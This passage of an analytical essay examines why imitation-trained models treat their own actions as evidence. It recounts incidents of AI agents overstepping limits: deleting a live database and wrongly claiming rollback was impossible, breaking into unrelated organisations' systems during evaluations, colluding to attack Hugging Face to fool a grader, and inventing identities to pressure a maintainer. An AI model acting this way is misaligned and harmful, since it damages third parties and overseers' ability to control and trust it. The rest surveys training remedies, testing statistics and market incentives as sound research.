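The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data by a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, but he did. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described rollback as covering database changes, though the same passage referred to the "development environment" and the lost database was a live one. The agent may have had reason to doubt that a rollback would work, but it was overconfident in stating that doubt as fact. If Lemkin had accepted the answer, he would have lost the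 data permanently.

Replit's response supports the case for checks outside the model. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. None of these measures depends on the agent judging correctly whether it has permission. But Replit announced them after the deletion, which shows the weakness of relying on people to foresee which barriers they will need.

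### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations that had no part in its tests. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner.

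The models therefore began with a false belief about the scope of the exercise. That belief came from Anthropic's instructions, not from an imitation delusion. Each model's behavior once the evidence began to contradict those instructions is more informative about the hazard.

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic says this assumption explains every run in which the model carried on, but its disclosure describes such reasoning in only those two. In the other two, the model may have known that the attack was out of bounds.

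Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections and because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. The organisations and the date were real. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model assumed they were part of the exercise.

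The case weakens the hope that detecting unfamiliarity is enough. Mythos 5 noticed unfamiliar details but wrongly took them as proof that the world around it was staged.

An imitation delusion could have strengthened the mistake. A careful security expert would publish such a package only in a simulation, so a model that mistook its own action for an expert's would become more confident that it was in one. However, Anthropic traces the model's belief that it was in a simulation to the security certificates and the date, and doesn't report testing whether the model became more confident after it acted. Poor reasoning from real observations is the simpler explanation.

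The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine it had reached belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. The model did harm because of its false belief, but it could still correct that belief. Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they do not show that newer models are generally better at stopping.

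The failures initially went unnoticed. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found the incidents only when it searched old records in July, though the earliest dated from April. That search missed a January case involving an early version of Opus 4.6, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity, so incidents this serious appear to be rare.

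In July, Anthropic blamed the test setup, which had misled the models, more than the models themselves. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the September assessment contradicts this explanation.

In a separate incident, investigators could test more directly whether a false belief was responsible. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get harmful code into a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. The model also invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute then repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it could cause harm but continued.

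A missing fact does not seem to be the whole cause, because Mythos 5 often continued after being given the relevant information. In the database example, by contrast, a model that learns from the log and the phone calls together would stop deleting once given the information that the manager had said no, because the engineers almost never deleted in that case. The institute also found that Mythos 5's reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated in a way that justified continuing. This looks more like rejecting a fact that stood in the way of the task than guessing about an unseen one.

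Anthropic also replayed the session from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The first phase of training works much the same way for all language models, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference by itself. Differences in later training are a more likely cause, though the replays don't show which ones.

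### The attack on Hugging Face

In the third case, the agents' own reasoning leaves less doubt. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI gave three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, access to the agents' reasoning and messages. They reported their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

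Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to find out how OpenAI would mark their work. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often knew they were doing something unintended. No agent in those transcripts concluded that the attack was part of its task. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

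The agents therefore did not need a false belief about permission to act. Better calibration about permission would not have stopped the agent that wrote those words, because it had already judged the question correctly. A few agents did act on ethical objections. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, because it thought the message would probably be unwelcome or manipulative. The researchers searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

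False beliefs still mattered, but they were about how the test would be marked. Within hours, the agents had found a forbidden shortcut to the test answers. They inferred from a paper about the test that an automated marker would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Because of this mistake, the agents made a long effort to fool the marker, which included the attack on Hugging Face. The mistake was an ordinary inference from a document, and there is no sign that an agent had taken its own action as evidence.

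Two smaller episodes come closer to the defect. In one, an agent proposed a risky step to the others, said it would proceed unless somebody objected, and waited about 40 seconds. When no reply came, it noted that there had been no veto and went ahead. Among people, silence after fair notice can mean that colleagues have considered a plan and accepted it. Here it meant almost nothing, because hardly anyone had time to answer. The agent imitated a consultation and treated the result as if the consultation had been real.

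In the other case, the agent that had posted the first message on the main message board later wrote that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously. The researchers think it did not fully understand that its own post had inspired the others. It seems to have mistaken an effect of its own action for an independent discovery, which is related to an imitation delusion. But a model that treats its actions as interventions could make the same mistake if it failed to trace their effects.

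Some agents cited their "peers" in the transcripts, which raises a similar problem. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack joined in. Agreement among copies of the same model, or of closely related ones, is much weaker evidence that a choice is sound than agreement among several hundred independent experts, because whatever led one copy astray probably affected the others too. An agent that took its peers' participation as a sign that the attack was acceptable would be giving it too much weight. The transcripts don't show how much the agents' peers influenced them.

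These findings are limited because the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable, and because the investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluation organisation behind the investigation, wants root-cause inquiries into such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement runs encouraged the misconduct. Without that information, nobody can say how much of the agents' persistence came from first learning to imitate human writing and how much came from later rewards for success.

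## Which training removes the defect, and in which situations

A permission check outside the model limits the damage a deluded system can do, but it doesn't change the false inference. Only training does, and some training that improves a model in most other respects doesn't fix this defect.

### Why size and more of the same data do not help

A developer's usual response to a weak model is to train a larger one on more data. A short proof by Douglas and colleagues shows why this fails here. An expert sees a hidden fact o and takes an action a, which leads to a result s. P(o) is how common each version of the fact is, π(a | o) is how often the expert takes action a after seeing o, and τ(s | a, o) is the true probability of the result. A model that trains on the actions and results without seeing o learns

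Q(s | a) = Σ τ(s | a, o) × P(o) × π(a | o) / P(a),

where the sum runs over all versions of the hidden fact. When the model picks the action itself, its choice doesn't depend on o, and the true probability of the result is

Σ τ(s | a, o) × P(o).

The two formulas differ by the factor π(a | o) / P(a), which reflects the expert's knowledge. A larger model or a longer record brings Q closer to the first formula but does not change the difference between the two.

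The engineers delete database tables only after a manager approves by phone. If the manager complains about every deletion he did not approve, their log will contain many deletions and no complaints. A model trained on a thousand entries will predict that its own deletions are unlikely to cause a complaint, when in fact 80% of them will. A model trained on a billion entries will make the same mistake with more certainty.

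A larger model can help if the data contains clues to the hidden fact and a smaller model misses them. For example, managers might tend to approve requests that quote a ticket number. A model that learns this pattern has less to guess, so its own actions mislead it less. If a delusion shrinks as models grow, the data probably contained clues to the hidden fact.

### Recording what the expert knew

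The most direct repair is to record the hidden variable. The firm could add a field to its log for the manager's answer, and the model would learn to delete a table only when the answer is yes. Its own deletion would then give it no further evidence of approval, because it would already have read the answer.

The field also has to be available when the model is in use. Robert and Qader (2026) review training methods that give a teacher information its student will lack later, in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. They borrow a rule from robotics that such information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. In one of their examples, a driving system learned with access to the exact layout of the scene, and a second system learned to imitate the first using only a camera. This worked because the camera images showed what the first system had known. A phone call leaves no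 trace in a deletion request, so a model trained with the field but used without it has to guess again.

Recording works well for a narrow job where the staff can list the few facts that determine what they do. Gao's objection applies to a general assistant, because people leave too much unsaid for anyone to write it all down.

### Asking the expert after the model has acted

Counterfactual teaching, the method that Ortega and colleagues proposed, leaves the hidden variable out of the record but needs an expert who knows it during training. Training repeats these steps:

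1. The trainer draws a version of the hidden fact at random and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives a probability to each action the expert might take, then samples its own action from those probabilities.
3. The expert says what they would have done. The model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log of the probability it gave to that answer.
4. The trainer discards the expert's answer and enters the model's own action in the history.
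5. The model predicts how the world will respond to its action, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the actual response.

If the session continues, the hidden fact stays the same, and the model and the expert both continue from the history that the model's action produced. The model chose its actions without access to the fact, so they carry no information about it. The model therefore predicts best when it doesn't treat its own past actions as evidence. In the example of the prize and the frog, a frog would appear half the time after the model opened box 1, and the model would learn to predict a frog with probability one half. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises these losses will treat all its past actions as interventions.

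DAgger, the standard remedy for compounding error, is a very similar procedure. A developer concerned only about compounding error could stop asking the expert once the model predicts the expert well. If there is a hidden variable, predicting the expert's own sessions well is not a reason to stop, because a deluded model does that too.

On all three of Vuorio and colleagues' simulated control tasks, DAgger quickly approached the performance of an imitator trained with access to the hidden variable. But the experts in these tests were trained networks, which DAgger can query any number of times. Human experts are expensive and may not be available.

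The expert must also know the hidden fact. An engineer who reads that the model has deleted a table, but doesn't know what the manager said, may assume the manager approved the deletion and advise erasing the backup. That advice would teach the model the delusion the training is supposed to remove.

A model trained with a well-informed expert is still an imitator. Suppose the engineers erase the backup after an approved deletion and restore the table after an unapproved one. After its own deletions, the trained model will erase the backup 20% of the time and restore the table the other 80%. It therefore deletes a table for good without approval in 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2% of all cases, compared with 16% for a deluded model. A person with the same information would phone the manager, but the model cannot learn to do that from engineers who already know his answer. Vuorio and colleagues also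 note that an imitator without the delusion may still be slow to discover the hidden fact, because finding out quickly can require deliberate exploration.

A firm can teach the model to ask by collecting demonstrations from people who see only what the model will see. They have to phone the manager themselves, and if the log includes their calls, the model can learn to make them too. This method also removes the hidden variable, but the firm has to pay people to work without information it could have given them.

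### Learning the repair from recordings alone

Developers would prefer to remove the defect using recordings they already have, but Ortega and colleagues described this as an open problem in 2021. Suppose a developer replays a session in which the expert pulled the first lever of a slot machine, and the model chooses the third. The recording doesn't show what the third lever would have paid or what the expert would have done next. The developer could switch to a session in which the expert pulled the third lever, but the expert probably had a reason for pulling it, so the best lever in that session may differ from the best lever in the original one.

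In 2022, Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings of an expert are enough to remove the defect under strong assumptions. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout each session, the expert must keep trying every action in every situation, and there must be infinitely many sessions of infinite length. The developer can then work out from each session how the world responds to each action. When the imitator acts, it compares the responses it gets with those in the recorded sessions, but doesn't treat its own choices as evidence about the hidden fact. It then does what the expert did, giving the most weight to the sessions that match.

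The slot machine with the slightly careless expert meets these assumptions, except for the infinite supply of data, because that expert sometimes pulls each lever. The boxes don't meet them, because an expert who always opens the right box never reveals a frog. The database log doesn't either if the engineers never delete a table without approval, because the log then has no examples of what happens when someone does. Recordings are therefore least useful for correcting the model's behaviour in the actions experts are strictest about, which tend to be the most dangerous.

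Vuorio and colleagues' practical method lets the model try things out. A network learns to infer the hidden fact from how the world responds to the imitator's own actions. The researchers use this network to add the inferred fact to the expert's recordings, then train the imitator on the completed recordings, so no expert has to answer questions. On the slot machine, the method closely matched an ideal imitator that treats its past actions as interventions. In the control tasks, it did as well as DAgger in two out of three and came close in the third. But it needed more training, and the model had to explore. Exploring is harmless in a simulator, but in the database it would mean deleting tables to find out whether anyone needs them.

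The assumption that the hidden fact stays fixed is also restrictive. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a car that passes through many stretches of road, each with its own hidden conditions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) says this line of work deals with a hidden context that is fixed throughout each episode. It also cites research on when an imitator can match the expert exactly by adjusting for common causes that are in the record. Those results are of little help with a language model, because a developer has to know which facts influence which to use them.

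### Retraining on real outcomes

A developer can retrain a model on its own attempts without an expert or access to the hidden variable. The developer lets the model act, records what happens and trains it further on these records. Its recorded actions don't depend on the hidden variable, so the factor π(a | o) / P(a) becomes 1 and the model learns the true probability of each result.

The proof by Douglas and colleagues relies on two conditions. The hidden fact must vary independently of the model's action, as it would in real use, and the record must include the real result. If a practice database has a simulated manager who approves half of requests, the model will learn that its deletions have a 50% chance of approval instead of 20%. If the manager's complaints never reach the record, the model cannot learn from them. Many developers already train models further on answers that people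 have rated, but this meets the second condition only if the raters can tell whether an answer is right.

Douglas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated padlock with 15 on/off switches. The switches started in random positions, and the player flipped one per turn until the positions matched a secret 15-bit code. Ten bits of the code were the same in every game, and the other five were random. The simulated experts knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 moves. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the experts' moves over 2,000 training steps. It could learn the ten fixed bits but had to guess the other five. Because the experts always set those five correctly, the model predicted that its own settings would open the padlock too.

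The researchers then let the model play, marked its unsuccessful games as failures, and trained it on these games for another 2,000 steps. For comparison, they trained a model from scratch for 4,000 steps on random moves.

| Model | Delusion measure | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Then retrained on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random moves | not reported | 0.05% |

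If the delusion measure is in nats, then on a geometric average the first model gave actual outcomes about a quarter of their correct probability, and the retrained model gave them about 84% of it.

The retrained model had learned that the padlock was probably still locked, but apparently not to keep trying other settings, which may explain why it opened hardly any more padlocks. Five switches have 32 possible settings, and a player who flips each switch once, one after another, tries only six of them and would open about 19% of padlocks. Both models did slightly worse than that. The model trained on random moves did far worse than either, which supports Douglas and colleagues' recommendation to learn the structure of a task by imitation first and remove the delusion afterwards.

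The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a very simple case. The researchers retrained and tested a three-layer network on the same kind of padlock, and each game had a clear result. The formal analysis covers only a single step with a hidden state, although an appendix outlines how to extend the proof to longer sequences. Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

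### Teachers that have seen the answer

On-policy distillation is a form of on-policy training in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model computes, at each point in that answer, the probabilities it would assign to the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. According to *Calibrating Teacher--Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the method was used in training Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

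This resembles counterfactual teaching with a model in place of the expert, so the teacher's information matters here too. A teacher that is only larger than the student gets the same text and has no more information about what that text leaves out. If it also treats the student's words as those of an informed author, it may pass on its own delusion.

In a newer version, called on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that has extra information, such as a worked solution. A teacher given the solution has access to the hidden fact, which brings the method closer to what Ortega and colleagues proposed. Robert and Qader write that more than two hundred works have followed the method's introduction.

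A teacher that knows more than the student may still be unable to improve it. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which the student must write a string of T identical bits. The student picks each bit by tossing a fair coin, so it succeeds with probability 2/2^T, or about 0.2% for ten bits. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's finished answer and recommends that bit at every position, so a string that followed its advice throughout would always be correct. But when the student chooses a bit, it has not yet produced the last one, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The training changes nothing because the teacher's advice, averaged over both possibilities, is the same coin toss the student already uses.

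In this example, the student stays uncertain about a fact it cannot see, because it averages over teachers that have seen different possible solutions. But none of those teachers hesitates or writes "wait" or "maybe", since each has seen a solution. The student can therefore learn to stop expressing uncertainty even when it still has to guess.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They gave a reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong and counted how often it used ten words that signal uncertainty, such as "perhaps" and "hmm". The model used an average of 182.5 of these words per answer without help and 8.8 with the full solution in view. They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers, either all written without help or all written with the solution in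 view, and tested the copies on problems without help.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH500 (a broader set) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| After training on answers written without help | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| After training on answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

All the training answers were correct, so the difference came from how the model had reached them. On-policy self-distillation with the full solution also reduced the AIME score by about 40%, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised it slightly. To test whether the missing words contributed to the drop, Kim and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a penalty for using them. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than with self-distillation.

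*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result for five models trained on their own answers with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All five did worse on AIME 2024, and the largest model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Robert and Qader warn that scores on this competition are unreliable because, with only 30 questions, each one is worth more than three percentage points. But the largest model's drop amounts to 11 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance alone.

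Robert and Qader describe a study in which the same extra information made reasoning models worse but improved models trained to follow instructions without reasoning at length. They also report that hints about the steps can teach a student more than the final answer does.

A model can express less doubt without becoming worse calibrated. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence after each answer. They tested two models on science questions and software tool use, with two forms of self-distillation. Average confidence rose in all eight comparisons, in one case to 99.6%, but their figures show that accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two narrowed each time. They nonetheless describe the rise in confidence as worsening overconfidence.

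More seriously, self-distillation could make stated confidence almost useless for spotting errors. When Qwen3-8B used tools, it gave a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one 39.6% of the time before self-distillation and 8.5% afterwards, because by then it stated nearly the same high confidence whether it was right or wrong. The other model improved on this measure in the same task, so the damage depends on the model.

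Zhang and colleagues have the student answer each training question several times. They calculate how often it is right and train it to state that rate as its confidence, while the teacher still guides the rest of the answer. On the tool task, Qwen3-8B went from 32.0 percentage points overconfident to 0.7 points underconfident, and its accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.6%. On the science questions, it became underconfident by 11.8 points. This method retrains the model's stated confidence on real outcomes, so it also depends on being able to check answers. Zhang and colleagues did not compare a model's confidence in its own choices with its confidence in an expert's, so their results are about overconfidence in general and do not isolate imitation delusion.

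### Situations that training never visited

Each of these repairs corrects a model in the situations its training covers. In the proof by Ortega and colleagues, the total loss averages over histories, weighting each by how often it occurs in training. A history that never occurs has no weight, so the proof does not show what the model will do after it.

The result then depends on whether the network has learned a general rule that its own actions are not evidence about hidden facts, or only a set of corrections for familiar cases. Suppose a developer retrains the database model during ordinary periods, until it gives a 20% probability of approval after its own deletions. The firm then declares a freeze by phone, and the true probability falls to 2%. A model with the general rule would still give 20%, which is too high but far better than the 100% it gave before retraining. A model that had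 only learned corrections for familiar requests might return to 100% when a request looked unusual.

There is some reason to expect models to learn the general rule. Chat models receive markers that separate their own messages from the user's, so they have the information the rule requires. But no training run covers every combination of a model's own words and other people's.

Evidence from related defects is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the tool task and tested it on chemistry questions. Its average calibration error was 0.36 with their repair and 0.60 without it, so much of the benefit carried over to the new subject. But the model became well calibrated only after further training on chemistry, which lowered the error with the repair to 0.13.

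Kim and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly raised scores on those problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. The fewer problems it trained on, the more it hurt performance on unseen ones. With reinforcement learning from correct answers, more training problems led to better results on new ones. A developer who tested self-distillation only on familiar problems would have seen shorter, more accurate answers and missed the harm on unseen problems.

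A more direct experiment would train a model on expert play in two games, each with its own hidden fact, then retrain it on its own attempts at only one of them. If the delusion also shrank in the other game, the model would have learned something more general than a correction for the game it was retrained on.

Without that kind of generalisation, rare situations have to appear in training. If one request in 10,000 comes during a freeze, 100,000 attempts at ordinary work will include only about ten requests made during one. A developer can add simulated freezes, but only after someone has thought of them.

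### How many trials a claim of safety requires

Testers can also check whether a repair holds by counting failures. Suppose the probability of failure on each trial is p and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p with 95% confidence is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

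| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total, instead of 30,000, to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000.

The trials have to be independent. Running the same 30 prompts a thousand times each mostly shows how the model handles those 30 prompts. The trials also have to resemble the cases the claim is about. If a tester draws 30,000 requests at random from ordinary work, and one in 10,000 comes during a freeze, only about three of them will come during a freeze. If the model handles all three correctly, solving (1 − p)^3 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 63% for its failure rate during a freeze. A model could pass a test for 1 failure in 10,000 overall and still fail more than half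 of the cases where failure would do the most damage.

The tester can instead simulate 30,000 different freeze requests. A test with no failures would support the claim for freezes if the simulation reproduces what matters about real requests, including unrecorded phone calls.

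## Whether sellers gain from removing it

A test with 30,000 simulated freezes costs money, and so does retraining a model on the cases it gets wrong. A safety researcher may want that work for its own sake, but a company weighs it against everything else its staff could do. The company's gain depends on how often the error happens, how much damage it does, who pays for the damage and whether anyone notices.

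### The case for the market

No published work appears to argue explicitly that market pressure will remove imitation delusions. Douglas and colleagues come closest, arguing that retraining a model on its own actions makes it more capable. Others argue that safety is profitable for AI in general, and much of their reasoning also applies to imitation delusions.

Delusions make an agent perform worse, and a customer would soon notice an assistant that kept repeating a losing choice, as the slot-machine imitators did. Training the model on its own attempts shrinks the delusion. Sellers who have never heard of the delusion still have enough reason to do this training, because it also raises the model's success rate.

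The gain is greatest on long jobs. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a mistake in any one of them ruins it, and the mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of its jobs (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90%. Cutting the error rate tenfold turns an agent that usually fails into one a firm could use, so the seller can charge for jobs it couldn't offer before.

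Good calibration also saves the customer work. A firm that can't tell which of its agent's actions are doubtful has to check all of them or risk missing mistakes. If the agent reliably flags the doubtful 2%, the firm can check only those.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Canadian parliamentarians that AI isn't used more widely mainly because people don't trust it, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He expects a "huge economic boost" from tools that companies build for a specific purpose and test for reliability. He criticised the industry, which he said is instead trying to build one system that replaces human workers at everything. If reliability is as profitable as he thinks, companies have been slow to pursue it.

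Unreliable models do hurt some sellers. In the comments on Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), someone who runs an AI security company writes that models searching for flaws in software seem unable to report that they found nothing. Instead, they make true but useless remarks, for example that a service lacks a login when its designers never intended one. The commenter calls such problems a bottleneck to widespread adoption.

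The argument also applies to dangerous errors if governments and the public refuse to tolerate them. A company that can't show its system is safe might then be unable to release it, so companies would need to do safety work to bring a product to market. Companies can also learn from products already in use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a policy of releasing systems step by step, so that experience with the current one helps make the next one safe. This works best for errors that appear often enough to learn from.

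Even for common errors, removing the delusion may add little to sales by itself. The retrained padlock model lost most of its false confidence but opened only slightly more padlocks. An agent's doubt is useful to a customer only if the agent can act on it, such as by asking someone or trying another approach.

### When a question is worth its price

Suppose an agent is about to take a step it can't undo and can ask a person first. Asking costs c = 1 in staff time and delay. Getting the step right is worth b = 10, and getting it wrong does damage of L = 10,000. The seller and the buyer together bear a share s of that damage, and other people bear the rest.

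If the agent asks, it gets the step right, which leaves b − c. If it goes ahead without asking and the probability of an error is p, the seller and the buyer can expect (1 − p) × b − p × s × L. They are better off if the agent asks when

b − c > (1 − p) × b − p × s × L,

which simplifies to

p > c / (b + sL).

| Share of the damage that the seller and the buyer bear | Error probability above which they prefer asking |
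|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0% | 10% |

Now suppose there are 10,000 such steps, each with a 0.5% chance of error. Asking every time would cost 10,000. Going ahead every time would cause about 50 errors and 500,000 in damage. If the seller and the buyer together bear 1% of the damage, they pay 5,000 and lose another 500 in failed steps, so they save 4,500 by not asking. Other people lose 495,000. This can happen without any delusion. The agent's estimate of the odds may be exactly right, and the seller may have set it up to act on them in the way that suits its customers.

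A delusion causes a different problem because the agent puts the wrong value of p into the rule. The model that deleted a database table without knowing whether the manager approved is about to erase the backup, and the true probability that it lacked approval is 80%. It should ask even if the seller and the buyer bear none of the damage, since 80% is far above the 10% threshold in the table's last row. But a deluded model puts the probability near zero, below every threshold in the table, so making the seller pay for all the damage instead of 1% of it would not lead the model to ask.

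If the engineers occasionally deleted tables without approval, the model's delusion would be milder, and its estimate of the error probability would be small but not zero. With a 20% approval rate and the 0.9% threshold, it would skip the question if the engineers had deleted fewer than about 1 in 440 of the tables they had no approval for. With the 0.01% threshold, that cutoff would fall to about 1 in 40,000. A seller that bears more of the damage therefore has reason to set a lower threshold, which would make some deluded models ask, but not those that learned from the strictest experts.

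For those models, the incentive has to work through the developer, who can retrain the model or make it ask before every step of a certain kind. The developer needs to know the true error rate and think the problem worth fixing. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks. In 5,000 of them, it makes a small mistake that costs the customer 10, for a total of 50,000. In one, it makes a mistake that costs 10,000, of which the seller and the buyer bear 1%, or 100. Fixing the small mistakes is worth 500 times as much to them as fixing the large one, and would be worth five times as much even if they bore all the damage.

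### Making the seller pay

Liability can make a seller bear a larger share of the damage. It matters most for people who never bought the product, such as the three organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests. They couldn't pressure Anthropic by taking their business elsewhere.

But courts can only award damages for harm that somebody discovers and traces to its source, and at least two of those organisations had noticed nothing. If courts award full damages but victims trace only one error in a hundred, the seller can expect to pay 1% of the damage, and the threshold for asking returns to 0.9%. A seller also can't pay more than it owns, so a firm with assets of 1,000 can pay at most 10% of damage of 10,000, whatever a court decides.

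Liability rules also differ in whether a victim has to prove that the seller was careless. If so, the seller can argue that no affordable test would have found a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks. If the seller is liable regardless of care, that argument fails, and the seller has a reason to look for such faults or to keep the product out of places where they would do great harm.

A contract may leave the buyer to bear the damage an agent causes. The damage then affects the seller only if it lowers the price the buyer will pay, which requires the buyer to know the risk. Suppose a firm tries out two agents on 500 tasks each. The first makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 tasks, and the second avoids such errors by asking a question in 1% of tasks. There is a 95% chance that the first agent will make no disastrous error in the trial, while the second will interrupt somebody about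 five times. On this evidence, the firm would mistake the more dangerous product for the better one and choose it.

Even a company that faces heavy losses may find a cheaper way to avoid them than changing the model. Replit, for example, responded to the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database by adding barriers outside the model. This is a sensible way to protect its customers, but if a delusion contributed to the deletion, it would remain when somebody used the same model without those barriers.

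### Tests that reward guessing

Buyers who can't measure rare errors themselves may rely on published test scores, which favour models that guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, compares language models to students in an exam. On most tests, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing. If that chance is 10%, a guess earns 0.1 points on average.

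In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggested that admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and have a 25% chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. One model responds "I don't know" to those 40 questions, and the other guesses.

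| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits doubt | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

The last column uses the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose probability of being right is p can then expect

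p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

These penalties are mild compared with the stakes in the constructed decision. An agent that should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.01% must be 99.99% confident to go ahead, which corresponds to a penalty of about 10,000 points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal penalty might reflect the harm an error would do in real use, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

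A developer that changes its model before the tests change will lose points to competitors that don't. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to build the penalties into the tests that companies already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which measures programming ability. They think adding more specialised tests for false claims would not be enough, citing the 2025 AI Index report's finding that such tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

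Penalties might also help against an imitation delusion, because the lost points give the developer a reason to look for the cause. They wouldn't make the deluded model more cautious. If it has mistaken its own guess for knowledge, its confidence will exceed the stated threshold and it will keep answering. The test would have to include tasks where the model acts on a guess about a missing fact and then has to judge its own position, which ordinary exam questions seldom require.

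Kalai and colleagues leave such facts out of their analysis. In their example, someone asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. The answer is wrong only because of something that isn't in the question, and they suggest extending their theory to cover such "hidden context". As it stands, the theory explains why models learn to guess and why developers haven't trained them out of it, but not why a model would treat its own guess as evidence.

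The paper also shows that improving a product can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first phase of training tends to produce well-calibrated models, and they reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Later training can make a model less calibrated because it optimizes for goals other than predicting text accurately. However, a model can be well calibrated about other people's text and still have a delusion.

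### Whether customers want to hear about doubt

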